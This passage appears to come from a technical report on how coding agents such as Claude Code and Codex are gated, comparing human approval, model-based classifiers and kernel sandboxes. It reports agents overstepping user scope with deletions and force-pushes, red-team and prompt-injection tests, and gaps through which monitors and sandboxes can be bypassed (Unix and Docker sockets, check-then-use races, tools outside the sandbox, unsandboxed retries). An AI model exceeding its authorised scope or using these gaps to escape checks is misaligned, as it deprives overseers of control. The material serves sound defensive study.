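A more important limit is that the danger was visible in the command's text. This makes the human result look worse, because nobody had to open a makefile or know which server a setting named to recognize it. It also means the study doesn't show how well people or auto mode would do when a harmless-looking command such as `make test` has a harmful effect. And since every test command was dangerous, the comparison doesn't measure false positives.

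Anthropic also has some evidence from ordinary work. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the actions, counting them as serious if they were at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates for everyday use.

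### Whether fewer prompts would restore attention

A defender of human approval can argue that the testers failed because the prompts were so frequent and dull. On this view, a gate should handle routine commands another way, such as with a sandbox, and prompt the user only about the few that matter.

The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's usage data. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Both figures come from users of the same product, so these users evidently can object when something seems worth reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a related pattern: experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have shifted their attention from single commands to the overall direction of the work.

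But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another design or having forgotten to mention a requirement, and a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command does. The 39% shows that users read plans, which is necessary for catching harm but not sufficient. Approving a plan also doesn't determine which commands the agent will later run to carry it out.

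*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, and a raw one-line command as the least informative of the common forms. Users also see fewer plans than command prompts, so it is difficult to tell whether they scrutinise plans because they see few of them or because they can understand them.

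The tester study suggests that reducing the number of prompts wouldn't be enough. Even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Habits from earlier work may explain some of that. People might also respond differently to a prompt that appears once a week, but nobody in the study faced prompts that rare.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated approval fatigue, assuming that each prompt makes the next approval more likely. Reducing prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The ranking of policies changed with the assumed strength of fatigue, so the simulation doesn't establish how many prompts are too many. It does identify the risk that a policy meant to reduce fatigue will remove prompts for commands that need review.

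Prompts are probably most useful when the user has information the gate can't have, such as whether a package release is due today. But a prompt that shows only `make test` gives the user no more information than the gate had, so it would also need to show what the recipe runs or which servers it tries to reach. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

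## Language models as judges of a proposed command

A *model-based classifier* is a language model that reads a proposed command and some context, then allows or blocks the command. The one in Claude Code's auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's 1,053 testers did. Model-based classifiers have an advantage over rules and parsers because they can consider where a command sends data, what the agent did earlier and what the user asked for, none of which is a property of the command alone.

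### One push, two verdicts

Using `git push` to send commits to a team's private repository is normally routine. If the repository is public, the same command may leak the company's code, because anyone can read the commits. Anthropic gives this case as the reason for a check it added to Claude Code's auto mode in 2026. Before a push runs, Claude Code looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

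Pushing to a public repository and pushing to a private one both contact the network and change a remote repository, so a gate that checks only for external side effects has to treat them alike. Reading the project's files wouldn't reliably show which kind of repository it is, because the hosting service stores the visibility setting and the repository's owner can change it there.

An ordinary program could look up whether a repository is public. Deciding whether particular commits belong there is harder, since open-source developers routinely push to public repositories. Anthropic's default rules block confidential material from going to a public repository unless it is part of that repository's own work, and someone or something has to judge whether it is. If Claude Code can't establish a repository's visibility, the classifier doesn't block the push for that reason alone, but judges the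 content against its other rules. This approach will let some leaks through, but it avoids blocking every push to an unfamiliar server.

### What reaches the classifier

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, except for the broad allow rules it has set aside. It then approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, though not writes to protected paths. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

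The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes tool output, because planted instructions enter a session through it.

Because of the second omission, if the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a list or made the name up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the omission protects against prompt injection.

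When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool output to the input, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the lowest false-negative rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The user's messages therefore seem to help mainly by letting the classifier allow commands that look dangerous but aren't.

The classifier is instructed to judge an action by what it would do, however it is worded. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the script, which it can do because the agent wrote the file through a tool call. It doesn't normally receive a makefile that was in the project before the session began, so `make test` is not much easier for it to judge than for a parser.

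Anthropic's classifier blocks a command that would forcibly delete a whole directory named by a shell variable if nothing in the conversation shows the variable's value. The agent can then look up the value and propose the command again with the full path written out.

### Two stages, and what follows a block

Auto mode's two stages save time and money. The first stage outputs only a yes or no and errs towards blocking, but most actions pass it. If it flags an action, the second stage gets the same input with a different final instruction, to reason before deciding. Because the rest of the prompt is unchanged, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

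If the second stage also flags the action, the action doesn't run. Claude receives the reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule, and Anthropic instructs it to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The user gets a notification and may approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a non-interactive run, there is no user to ask, so the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with something else.

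Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict. This is default deny applied to the judge itself.

### How often auto mode is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, but its default model is now Sonnet 5.

| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 artificial data leaks |
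|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Suppose again that 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With both stages, auto mode would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions and miss fewer than two of the dangerous ones. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 850 and miss fewer than one. Adding the second stage spares the user about 810 false blocks for roughly one extra miss, which looks like a good trade unless the missed action does serious damage, such as deleting a production database.

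The estimate of two misses is rough because the 95% interval around the 17% is about 9% to 30%, or one to three misses in this example.

A false block usually leads to one retry with a different approach, so the number of blocks is a poor measure of how much good the classifier does. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions under review has about a 10% chance of at least one false block, so the Gusto figure is also consistent with a classifier that caught nothing dangerous.

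The classifier missed a smaller share of the artificial leaks than of the real overeager actions, even though many of the leaks were disguised. One likely reason is that nothing the user said could be taken as permission for a leak, whereas an overeager action usually goes a step or two beyond something the user asked for.

### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier had correctly identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a change to infrastructure, but had wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

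In one example, the user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the history of a remote branch. The user had asked for work on that pull request but hadn't mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as if it also covered the new action.

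A command's effects don't show whether the user consented to it. Suppose an agent deletes a remote branch called `old-login`. The deletion is fine if the user asked for it, but not if the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and meant the local ones. The command and its effect on the server are the same in both cases, so even a gate with a complete and correct list of effects would still need information about what the user requested.

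Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. The model evidently doesn't always follow these instructions. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not clear the block, but an approval that also names the branch can. Each approval covers one action unless the user makes it a standing approval.

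The user can also prohibit actions. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that a condition for lifting it has been met. But Claude Code keeps no separate record of the ban, so the ban may be lost if the message is removed when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for any prohibition that must hold.

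Handing work from one agent to another can also obscure what the user consented to. The second agent receives the first agent's instructions where the user's request would normally be, so everything in them looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

### Codex's automatic reviewer

OpenAI's equivalent for Codex is narrower. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent reviews only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a command that needs to leave the sandbox, a network connection that the sandbox has blocked, or an edit outside the permitted directories. A command that can run within the sandbox's limits runs without review. Users have to switch the feature on, since approval requests go to the user by default.

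The sandbox detects an attempt to reach the network or write elsewhere, and the model decides whether to permit it. This division of work is sensible because the model can judge a specific request, such as the tests behind `make test` trying to contact a server, rather than predict from the command alone what the tests might do.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the model reviews | Most actions that no rule covers, other than reads and edits in the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or that otherwise need approval |
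| What it receives | User messages, tool calls and CLAUDE.md | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and tool output |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |

The Codex reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. After a denial, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer then assesses the action again and may still refuse it.

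*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's own use of the system. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

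The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had themselves approved. It therefore rarely blocks what users would allow, but this figure accurately measures false positives only if the users were always right, and people approve many requests without reading them. On artificial tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection. Its miss rate of about 10% on overeager actions isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because Anthropic's cases came from real sessions.

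Trębacz and colleagues don't present the reviewer as a security guarantee. Testers misled it into approving some commands, and a model hiding its aims could make a request sound innocent or do damage inside the sandbox.

### Requests that leave the scope open

Developers often give instructions that state a goal but don't specify exactly which objects to act on, such as "cancel my stale jobs". In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 such requests. The tasks were deleting git branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests varied in how explicit they were, how many objects they might cover, and whether the objects belonged to a low-impact or high-impact environment.

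For each task, an answer key listed the objects the agent was allowed to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks with simulated tools and attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model labeled each action by comparing it with the key. A person agreed with the second model's labels on 88% of a sample of 50 actions.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
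|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skip review | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%. In the high-impact environment, its miss rate was lower (74.7% against 88.1%), but it blocked nearly four times the share of authorised actions. It seems to have become more cautious overall without getting much better at telling authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

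The third row of the table partly reflects how the test was built. The simulated cluster kept its list of jobs in a file inside the project, so editing that file counted as cancelling a job. On most real clusters, such an edit would change nothing outside the workspace. But some teams describe their servers in project files and apply changes to those files automatically. For these teams, an edit that auto mode never reviews can later have a large external side effect.

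Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their figures with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden objects next to each other. The classifier's 70.3% miss rate on the actions it did review is still surprisingly high for a model told not to treat vague requests as authorisation.

In a follow-up study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with the Qwen team's Qwen Code. Claude Code's checker allowed 54% of the out-of-scope actions, Codex's allowed 93% and Qwen Code's allowed 80%. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions at a significantly higher rate than authorised ones.

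Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, the answer key might permit changes only to the user's own files even though the request hadn't mentioned ownership. A person reading the conversation couldn't have known about such a rule either. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component it covered, and had the checkers judge the recorded actions again.

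| Checker | Out-of-scope actions allowed: original request | Out-of-scope actions allowed: scope stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | Authorised actions blocked: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which rarely happens when a developer only makes a gate stricter or laxer. But these numbers aren't a fair basis for ranking the checkers, because each judged its own agent's actions.

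The sentence stating the scope helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with this sentence included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues wrote the sentences from the answer key, which made them complete and correct. A busy developer will leave things out, and nobody has tested how well the checkers work with a partial statement.

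The requests are also only partly to blame. If a request doesn't say whose files the agent may delete, a gate meant to enforce consent should stop and ask, but the checkers mostly let the deletion through. Asking every time has its own drawbacks, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure. These tests also don't show how often real requests are this vague. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents without any gate on 2,208 requests. They found that 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted went beyond the intended target or scope, but nearly all of those requests were vague by design.

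### Stronger models and more context

Replacing the checker's model with a stronger one didn't reliably help. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer the second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. However, Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at recognising both risk and intent in OpenAI's own tests, so the result may depend on whether evidence of the intent is available.

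Tool output helped the checkers only when the scope was stated. In tests of nine models under the same procedure, adding tool output to the original requests barely changed the miss rate, which was 62% with it and 58% without. When the scope was stated, adding tool output cut misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. In those cases, the command contains only an identifier, and the owner's name appears in an earlier listing.

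This result quantifies what a checker can lose when it doesn't receive tool output. Yang and colleagues didn't test tool output that contained planted instructions, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic made the wrong choice.

The Codex reviewer had a different weakness. It rates an action's risk separately from whether the user authorised it, and a low risk rating can outweigh a lack of authorisation. In one repetition with the scope stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. That policy might be reasonable for a gate meant to prevent serious harm, but it doesn't enforce the user's instructions.

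Unlike a rule, a model-based classifier can also give different answers about the same command on different runs. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times under the original requests and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Tests therefore give only a rough estimate of how often a classifier will be right.

### Later changes and deliberate attacks

Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the machine. Besides checking a push's destination, Claude Code now runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier. A test for external side effects would not detect that loss. Anthropic also added rules about which data may go where, and a category of actions that the classifier should block even if the user asks for them. This category includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination,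 so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Some of these changes followed a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never received. On this second set, auto mode caught about half the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unfamiliar attacks suggests that the changes generalize beyond the attacks used to make them. The 7% applies to attacks designed to succeed, and Anthropic says it isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

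Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to test prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of the result. Auto-review made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where the attack success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The agents used a web browser as well as other tools, so the figures aren't specific to shell commands.

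## Sandboxes that enforce limits at the system call

Codex's automatic reviewer doesn't need to predict what a command will do, because the sandbox stops any command that tries to exceed the sandbox's limits. The kernel also enforces those limits using better information than the command text contains.

A program can compute on its own, but it needs a system call to reach a file or a server. By the time it makes that call, the shell has expanded every alias, variable and wildcard, the interpreter has run the script up to that line, and the program has determined which file or address to use. The kernel receives that specific request and can refuse it.

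### The running example as system calls

Suppose the makefile's `test` target runs `python3 tests.py`, and the tests query a database on another machine and save their timings in the user's home directory. The line `git fetch; make test | tee log.txt` would produce the system calls below. The list is simplified and omits the many calls that load libraries.

| Program | System call | Purpose | External side effect? |
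|---|---|---|---|
| `git` | `openat(".git/config", read)` | Find the address of `origin` | No |
| `git` | `connect(192.0.2.10, port 443)` | Contact the Git server | **Yes** |
| `git` | `openat(".git/FETCH_HEAD", write)` | Record what it fetched | No |
| `make` | `openat("Makefile", read)` | Find the recipe | No |
| `make` | `execve("/usr/bin/python3", …)` | Start the tests | No |
| `python3` | `openat("tests.py", read)` | Load the tests | No |
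| `python3` | `connect(192.0.2.55, port 5432)` | Query the database | **Yes** |
| `python3` | `openat("/home/ana/timings.csv", write)` | Save the timings | **Yes** |
| `tee` | `openat("log.txt", write)` | Save the output | No |

Three of these calls have an external side effect. The command's text suggests only one of them, the contact with the Git server. The other two come from a script that the command doesn't name, but they reach the kernel in the same form.

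The kernel also resolves file paths. When `tee` opens `log.txt`, the kernel looks up the name in the current directory and follows any symbolic link. A kernel check therefore applies to the file that `tee` would actually write to, which a text rule for `tee log.txt` can't identify.

A default-deny rule for `make test` would have to ensure that every possible run stays within the tolerated effects *C*. A sandbox checks only the system calls made in the actual run and refuses any whose effect lies outside *C*. This works whatever the makefile contains, and Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the sandbox doesn't have to predict what the command will do. But *C* must be something the kernel can express, such as "no writes outside this directory" rather than "no changes to customer records".

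Blocking a system call, unlike refusing a whole command line, can let the rest of the line run. If the sandbox keeps `git fetch` off the network, the shell still runs `make test`, because a semicolon between two commands lets the second run even if the first fails. The line's exit status comes from `tee`, so an agent that checks only that status won't notice that the fetch failed.

### Early attempts to check system calls

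Researchers built tools to check system calls long before coding agents existed. Many of these tools *interposed* on the calls, meaning they intercepted each one, compared it with a policy, and either passed it on or refused it. A 2003 paper by Tal Garfinkel described practical problems with these tools, including inaccurate copies of the kernel's records and overlooked indirect routes to a file. In 2007, Robert Watson showed that a program could defeat several such tools by changing a call's arguments after the tool checked them but before the kernel used them.

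This is the same gap between time of check and time of use, but here it lasts microseconds. It arises because a path is too long to fit in a processor register, so the program leaves the text in its own memory and passes the kernel a *pointer*, the memory address where the text begins. If the checker reads the text and the kernel then reads it again, the text may have changed in between.

Later designs avoid the second reading. Linux's seccomp filters never follow pointers. Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism, checks access inside the kernel, on the file the kernel has already found.

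### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A Linux *namespace* gives a process its own version of some part of the system. A mount namespace gives it its own arrangement of files and directories, and a network namespace gives it its own network connections, possibly none. The program Bubblewrap sets up namespaces and starts a command inside them without administrator rights.

Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, shows how Codex uses bubblewrap for a command that may write to the workspace:

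1. Bubblewrap mounts the whole file system read-only.
2. It mounts the project directory again on top, this time writable.
3. It mounts the project's `.git` directory once more, read-only.
4. It gives the command its own process namespace, in which the machine's other processes don't appear.
5. It starts Bash with the agent's command, and kills it if Codex exits.

Python fails to write `/home/ana/timings.csv` because, for that process, the home directory is on a read-only file system. If the network namespace is empty, the `connect` calls fail too. According to Anthropic, a program that tries to open its own connection from Claude Code's Linux sandbox typically gets the error "Network is unreachable".

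Namespaces offer only coarse control, however. They can make a directory writable, read-only or missing, and they can turn network access on or off, but they can't allow one server and block another. Claude Code therefore runs the command in an isolated network namespace and relays its traffic to an outside proxy, which filters it by domain.

Bubblewrap also needs permission to create *user namespaces*, which let an ordinary user set up the other kinds of namespace. Ubuntu has restricted this by default since version 24.04, so developers may have to install an extra security profile. Bubblewrap may not start inside a container that lacks the necessary privileges.

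### Seccomp filters

A *seccomp filter* is a small program that a process installs for itself, and the kernel runs it at every system call the process makes. The filter receives the call number, the processor type and the values in the argument registers. It can let the call proceed, return an error or kill the process, among other options.

When `tee` opens `log.txt` on an ordinary 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, the filter receives roughly this:

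| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 257 | The call is `openat` |
| −100 | Start from the current directory |
| A memory location | The path begins here |
| 577 | Open for writing, create the file if necessary, and empty it first |

The filter can detect that a process is trying to overwrite a file, but not which file. Refusing all such calls would block writes to `log.txt` along with everything else. The filter also can't identify the server in a `connect` call, because the server's address, like the file's name, is in memory that the filter can't read. The earlier `socket` call, which creates the connection's endpoint, takes only plain numbers, one of which distinguishes internet connections from local ones. A filter can therefore block all internet connections, but not just those to a particular server.

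The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes seccomp as a tool for sandbox developers to reduce how much of the kernel a program can reach, and states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox." A filter can pass a call to an ordinary program for a decision. That program may need to read the caller's memory, which reintroduces the race between checking an argument and using it, so the documentation advises copying all the arguments before deciding.

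### Landlock

Landlock can take paths into account. Salaün (2026) describes it as a way for any process, including an unprivileged one, to restrict itself. The process lists the kinds of access it wants to control and adds rules that allow some of them in particular directories. Once the restrictions are in force, the process can add more but can't remove any.

Each set of rules forms a layer, and a process can have up to 16. Let *Hᵢ* be the kinds of access that layer *i* controls. Landlock permits access of kind *r* to file *f* if, for every layer *i*:

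*r* ∉ *Hᵢ*, or some rule in layer *i* grants *r* on *f* or on a directory above it

Suppose a single layer controls reading and writing, with one rule that allows reading in `/usr` and another that allows both in `/home/ana/project`. `tee` can write `log.txt` in the project, but Python can't write `/home/ana/timings.csv` because no rule covers it. Default deny applies only to the kinds of access that the layer lists. Any other kind, including one the policy writer forgot, stays as it was, except for moving files between directories.

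Landlock's network rules are cruder. They specify TCP and UDP ports, the numbers that identify services on a machine, but not the machine itself. A rule that allows connections to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, therefore allows them to any web server.

According to Salaün, Landlock also can't currently restrict some file operations, including changes to a file's permissions or owner. Linux's ordinary permissions still apply, but they usually let users change the permissions of their own files, which is an external side effect if the file is outside the workspace. A read-only mount blocks such changes, which is one reason to prefer bubblewrap or combine it with Landlock.

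Landlock's controls depend on the kernel version. It first restricted access to files, and its developers later added TCP ports, local sockets and UDP ports. Salaün's documentation dated June 2026 describes rules only for files and ports. The October edition adds rules for namespaces and *capabilities*, the separate permissions that make up an administrator's rights in Linux. A program that follows the recommended practice drops any restrictions the running kernel doesn't support, so the same sandbox can be weaker on an older kernel.

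### Seatbelt, and the lack of an equivalent on Windows

On macOS, both agents use *Seatbelt*, a sandboxing framework built into the system. Codex passes each command to `sandbox-exec` with a profile, a written policy that the operating system enforces. One profile can cover both files and connections. By default, Seatbelt blocks every connection from Claude Code's sandbox except the one to the sandbox's own proxy. Seatbelt compares file rules with the resolved path. Since `/tmp` is a symbolic link to `/private/tmp`, a rule for the temporary directory has to name `/private/tmp`.

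Seatbelt can also apply a rule to files that don't exist yet. When a user runs all of Claude Code inside Anthropic's *sandbox runtime*, the package behind its command sandbox, the runtime forbids writes to Git's hooks, among other files. On macOS, according to Anthropic, the check happens at each write, so it covers a repository that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of forbidden paths once, at launch, so the list omits anything created later.

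OpenAI found no comparable facility in Windows when it built a Windows sandbox for Codex. The stronger version it settled on runs commands as separate users with few privileges and restricts them with file permissions and firewall rules. Claude Code has no sandbox on native Windows but still runs commands there.

| Mechanism | What it can control about files | What it can control about the network |
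|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Which directories exist and which are writable | Whether the process has a network at all |
| Seccomp | Whether the process opens files for writing, but not which files | Which kinds of connection the process may create |
| Landlock | Which paths the process may open, and for what | Which ports it may use |
| Seatbelt | Which paths the process may open, and for what | Which connections it may make, such as only one to a local proxy |

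### What Claude Code and Codex enforce by default

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on by default? | No | Yes |
| Linux mechanisms | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter for local sockets | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |
| Where commands can write | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added | The workspace, which includes temporary directories |
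| What stays read-only there | The agent's own settings, Git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files and a few others | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| Network | No domains allowed at first; a new one needs approval | Off |

These limits apply to everything a command starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples of programs that inherit them. Seccomp filters and Landlock rules also pass from parent to child process. In the running example, `make` starts inside the sandbox, so `python3` and anything it starts run there too.

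Under Codex's defaults, the database query and the write to the timings file in the running example will fail. `git fetch` will also fail, because the sandbox blocks both its network access and its writes to `.git`. A commit has to run outside the sandbox because it writes to `.git`, even though it changes nothing outside the workspace. Claude Code blocks writes only to the parts of `.git` that can change what Git runs, so a commit normally works inside its sandbox.

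The two products also respond differently when the sandbox isn't available. If a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, although a setting makes it exit instead. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command on macOS if the system can't enforce the chosen policy, and rejects policies that the Linux or Windows sandbox doesn't support. Codex's behaviour is safer, because a developer who has turned the sandbox on may not notice that it never started.

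Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file limits and network limits depend on each other. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, including files that contain credentials, which a command could send out if there were no network limit. If there were no file limit, a command could alter the system to restore its network access.

The sandbox limits where a command can write and connect, but text rules are still useful for commands that the user wants to approve each time. In Claude Code's *auto-allow* mode, sandboxed commands mostly run without a prompt, but deny rules still block commands, and an ask rule for `git push` still prompts even if the user has allowed the server's domain.

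### How much work stays inside

Anthropic found that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. In OpenAI's sample of Codex actions, most also stayed inside the sandbox. These results suggest that most of what a coding agent does needs neither the open network nor the rest of the disk.

Fewer prompts should help with approval fatigue, but the 84% reduction doesn't measure safety. Anthropic says sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts but doesn't report how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped or let through. Its engineers may also work on projects that suit a sandbox better than most. The baseline system required approval for nearly every command, so a developer who already uses auto mode has far fewer prompts to eliminate.

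There doesn't seem to be a direct comparison of sandboxes and command gates, though one would be more useful. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation systems and access-control systems against attackers, but almost never against one another on a shared benchmark. There is therefore no sandbox miss rate to compare with those of the classifiers.

Anthropic's claims about sandboxing have become more modest. The engineering post that introduced the feature said sandboxing ensures even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". The current documentation says sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary", and lists its limitations.

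### An action without its purpose

A system call specifies the operation a program requests, but not the reason for it. The kernel can't distinguish a push to a public repository from one to a private repository on the same hosting service, because in both cases Git connects to the same service and sends encrypted data. The kernel also has no access to the user's conversation with the agent.

OpenAI similarly notes that Codex's network rules limit where traffic can go but don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. Once a user allows a server, the sandbox permits both harmful and harmless requests to it.

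### Harm inside the workspace

Both sandboxes let commands write to the workspace, because an agent that couldn't edit the project would be of little use. They therefore don't protect uncommitted work.

A file written in the workspace can also cause an external side effect later. OpenAI advises users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package-manager hooks as sensitive, because other tools or people may run those files outside the sandbox. For example, if an agent edits `tests.py` in the sandbox and the developer then runs `make test` in an ordinary terminal, the tests run with all of the developer's access, since the sandbox restricts only the commands run inside it.

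The protected paths in both products deal only with the worst cases, such as settings that could give the agent more permissions.

The size of the workspace matters as well. A configuration OpenAI published for its own engineers makes `~/development` an extra writable directory. If the engineers keep all their projects there, an agent working on one of them can write to the others, and the sandbox won't treat those writes as external changes.

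### Work handed to a process outside

Programs on the same machine often communicate through *Unix sockets*, local connection points that usually look like files. If a sandboxed command can connect to a service outside the sandbox, that service may use its own permissions to carry out the command's requests. If a request involves changing files, the kernel handles a permitted local connection from the command and separate file changes from the service, which the sandbox does not restrict.

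Docker's background service, which manages containers, can read and write almost anything on the machine, so Anthropic warns that permission to use Docker's socket effectively grants access to the host system. On macOS, one program can control another by sending it messages called Apple Events. The sandbox blocks these by default, and Anthropic says that allowing them means running code is no longer isolated.

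Claude Code's Linux sandbox can block Unix sockets only if its optional seccomp filter is installed. Seccomp suits this job because the kind of socket is one of the plain numbers that a filter receives.

### Tools that run outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, so a sandbox setting that hides a file from shell commands doesn't stop the Read tool from opening it. Hooks and local MCP servers, separate programs that give an agent extra tools, also run outside the sandbox. OpenAI lists similar exceptions for Codex, including MCP servers, app connectors and browser control.

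A user can instead run the whole agent inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine, so that the limits on its commands also apply to its file tools, hooks and local servers. Anthropic doesn't consider the command sandbox sufficient by itself for unattended runs, and describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation because it has its own kernel. Sandboxes also have bugs. Rashidi records flaws that vendors have patched, and experiments in which AI models broke out of deliberately weakened containers.

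### Exceptions for work that needs the host

Some ordinary tools don't work in the sandbox. For Claude Code, Anthropic's list includes `docker`, the file-watching program `watchman`, and, on macOS, Git when it connects over SSH. On Linux, a sandboxed command also has its own private `localhost`, the name a machine uses for itself, so tests can't connect directly to a database the developer has started on the same computer.

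When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may propose rerunning it outside the sandbox. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user, and in auto mode the classifier decides. But an existing allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a developer who once chose "don't ask again" for `make test` has also allowed it to run without the sandbox. A strict mode turns these retries off.

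Users can also list commands that should always run outside the sandbox. Claude Code matches commands to this list by their text, using the same kind of pattern as an allow rule. A line runs outside the sandbox only if every command in it is on the list and it contains no redirection to a file. It then runs with the user's full access and without the domain filter.

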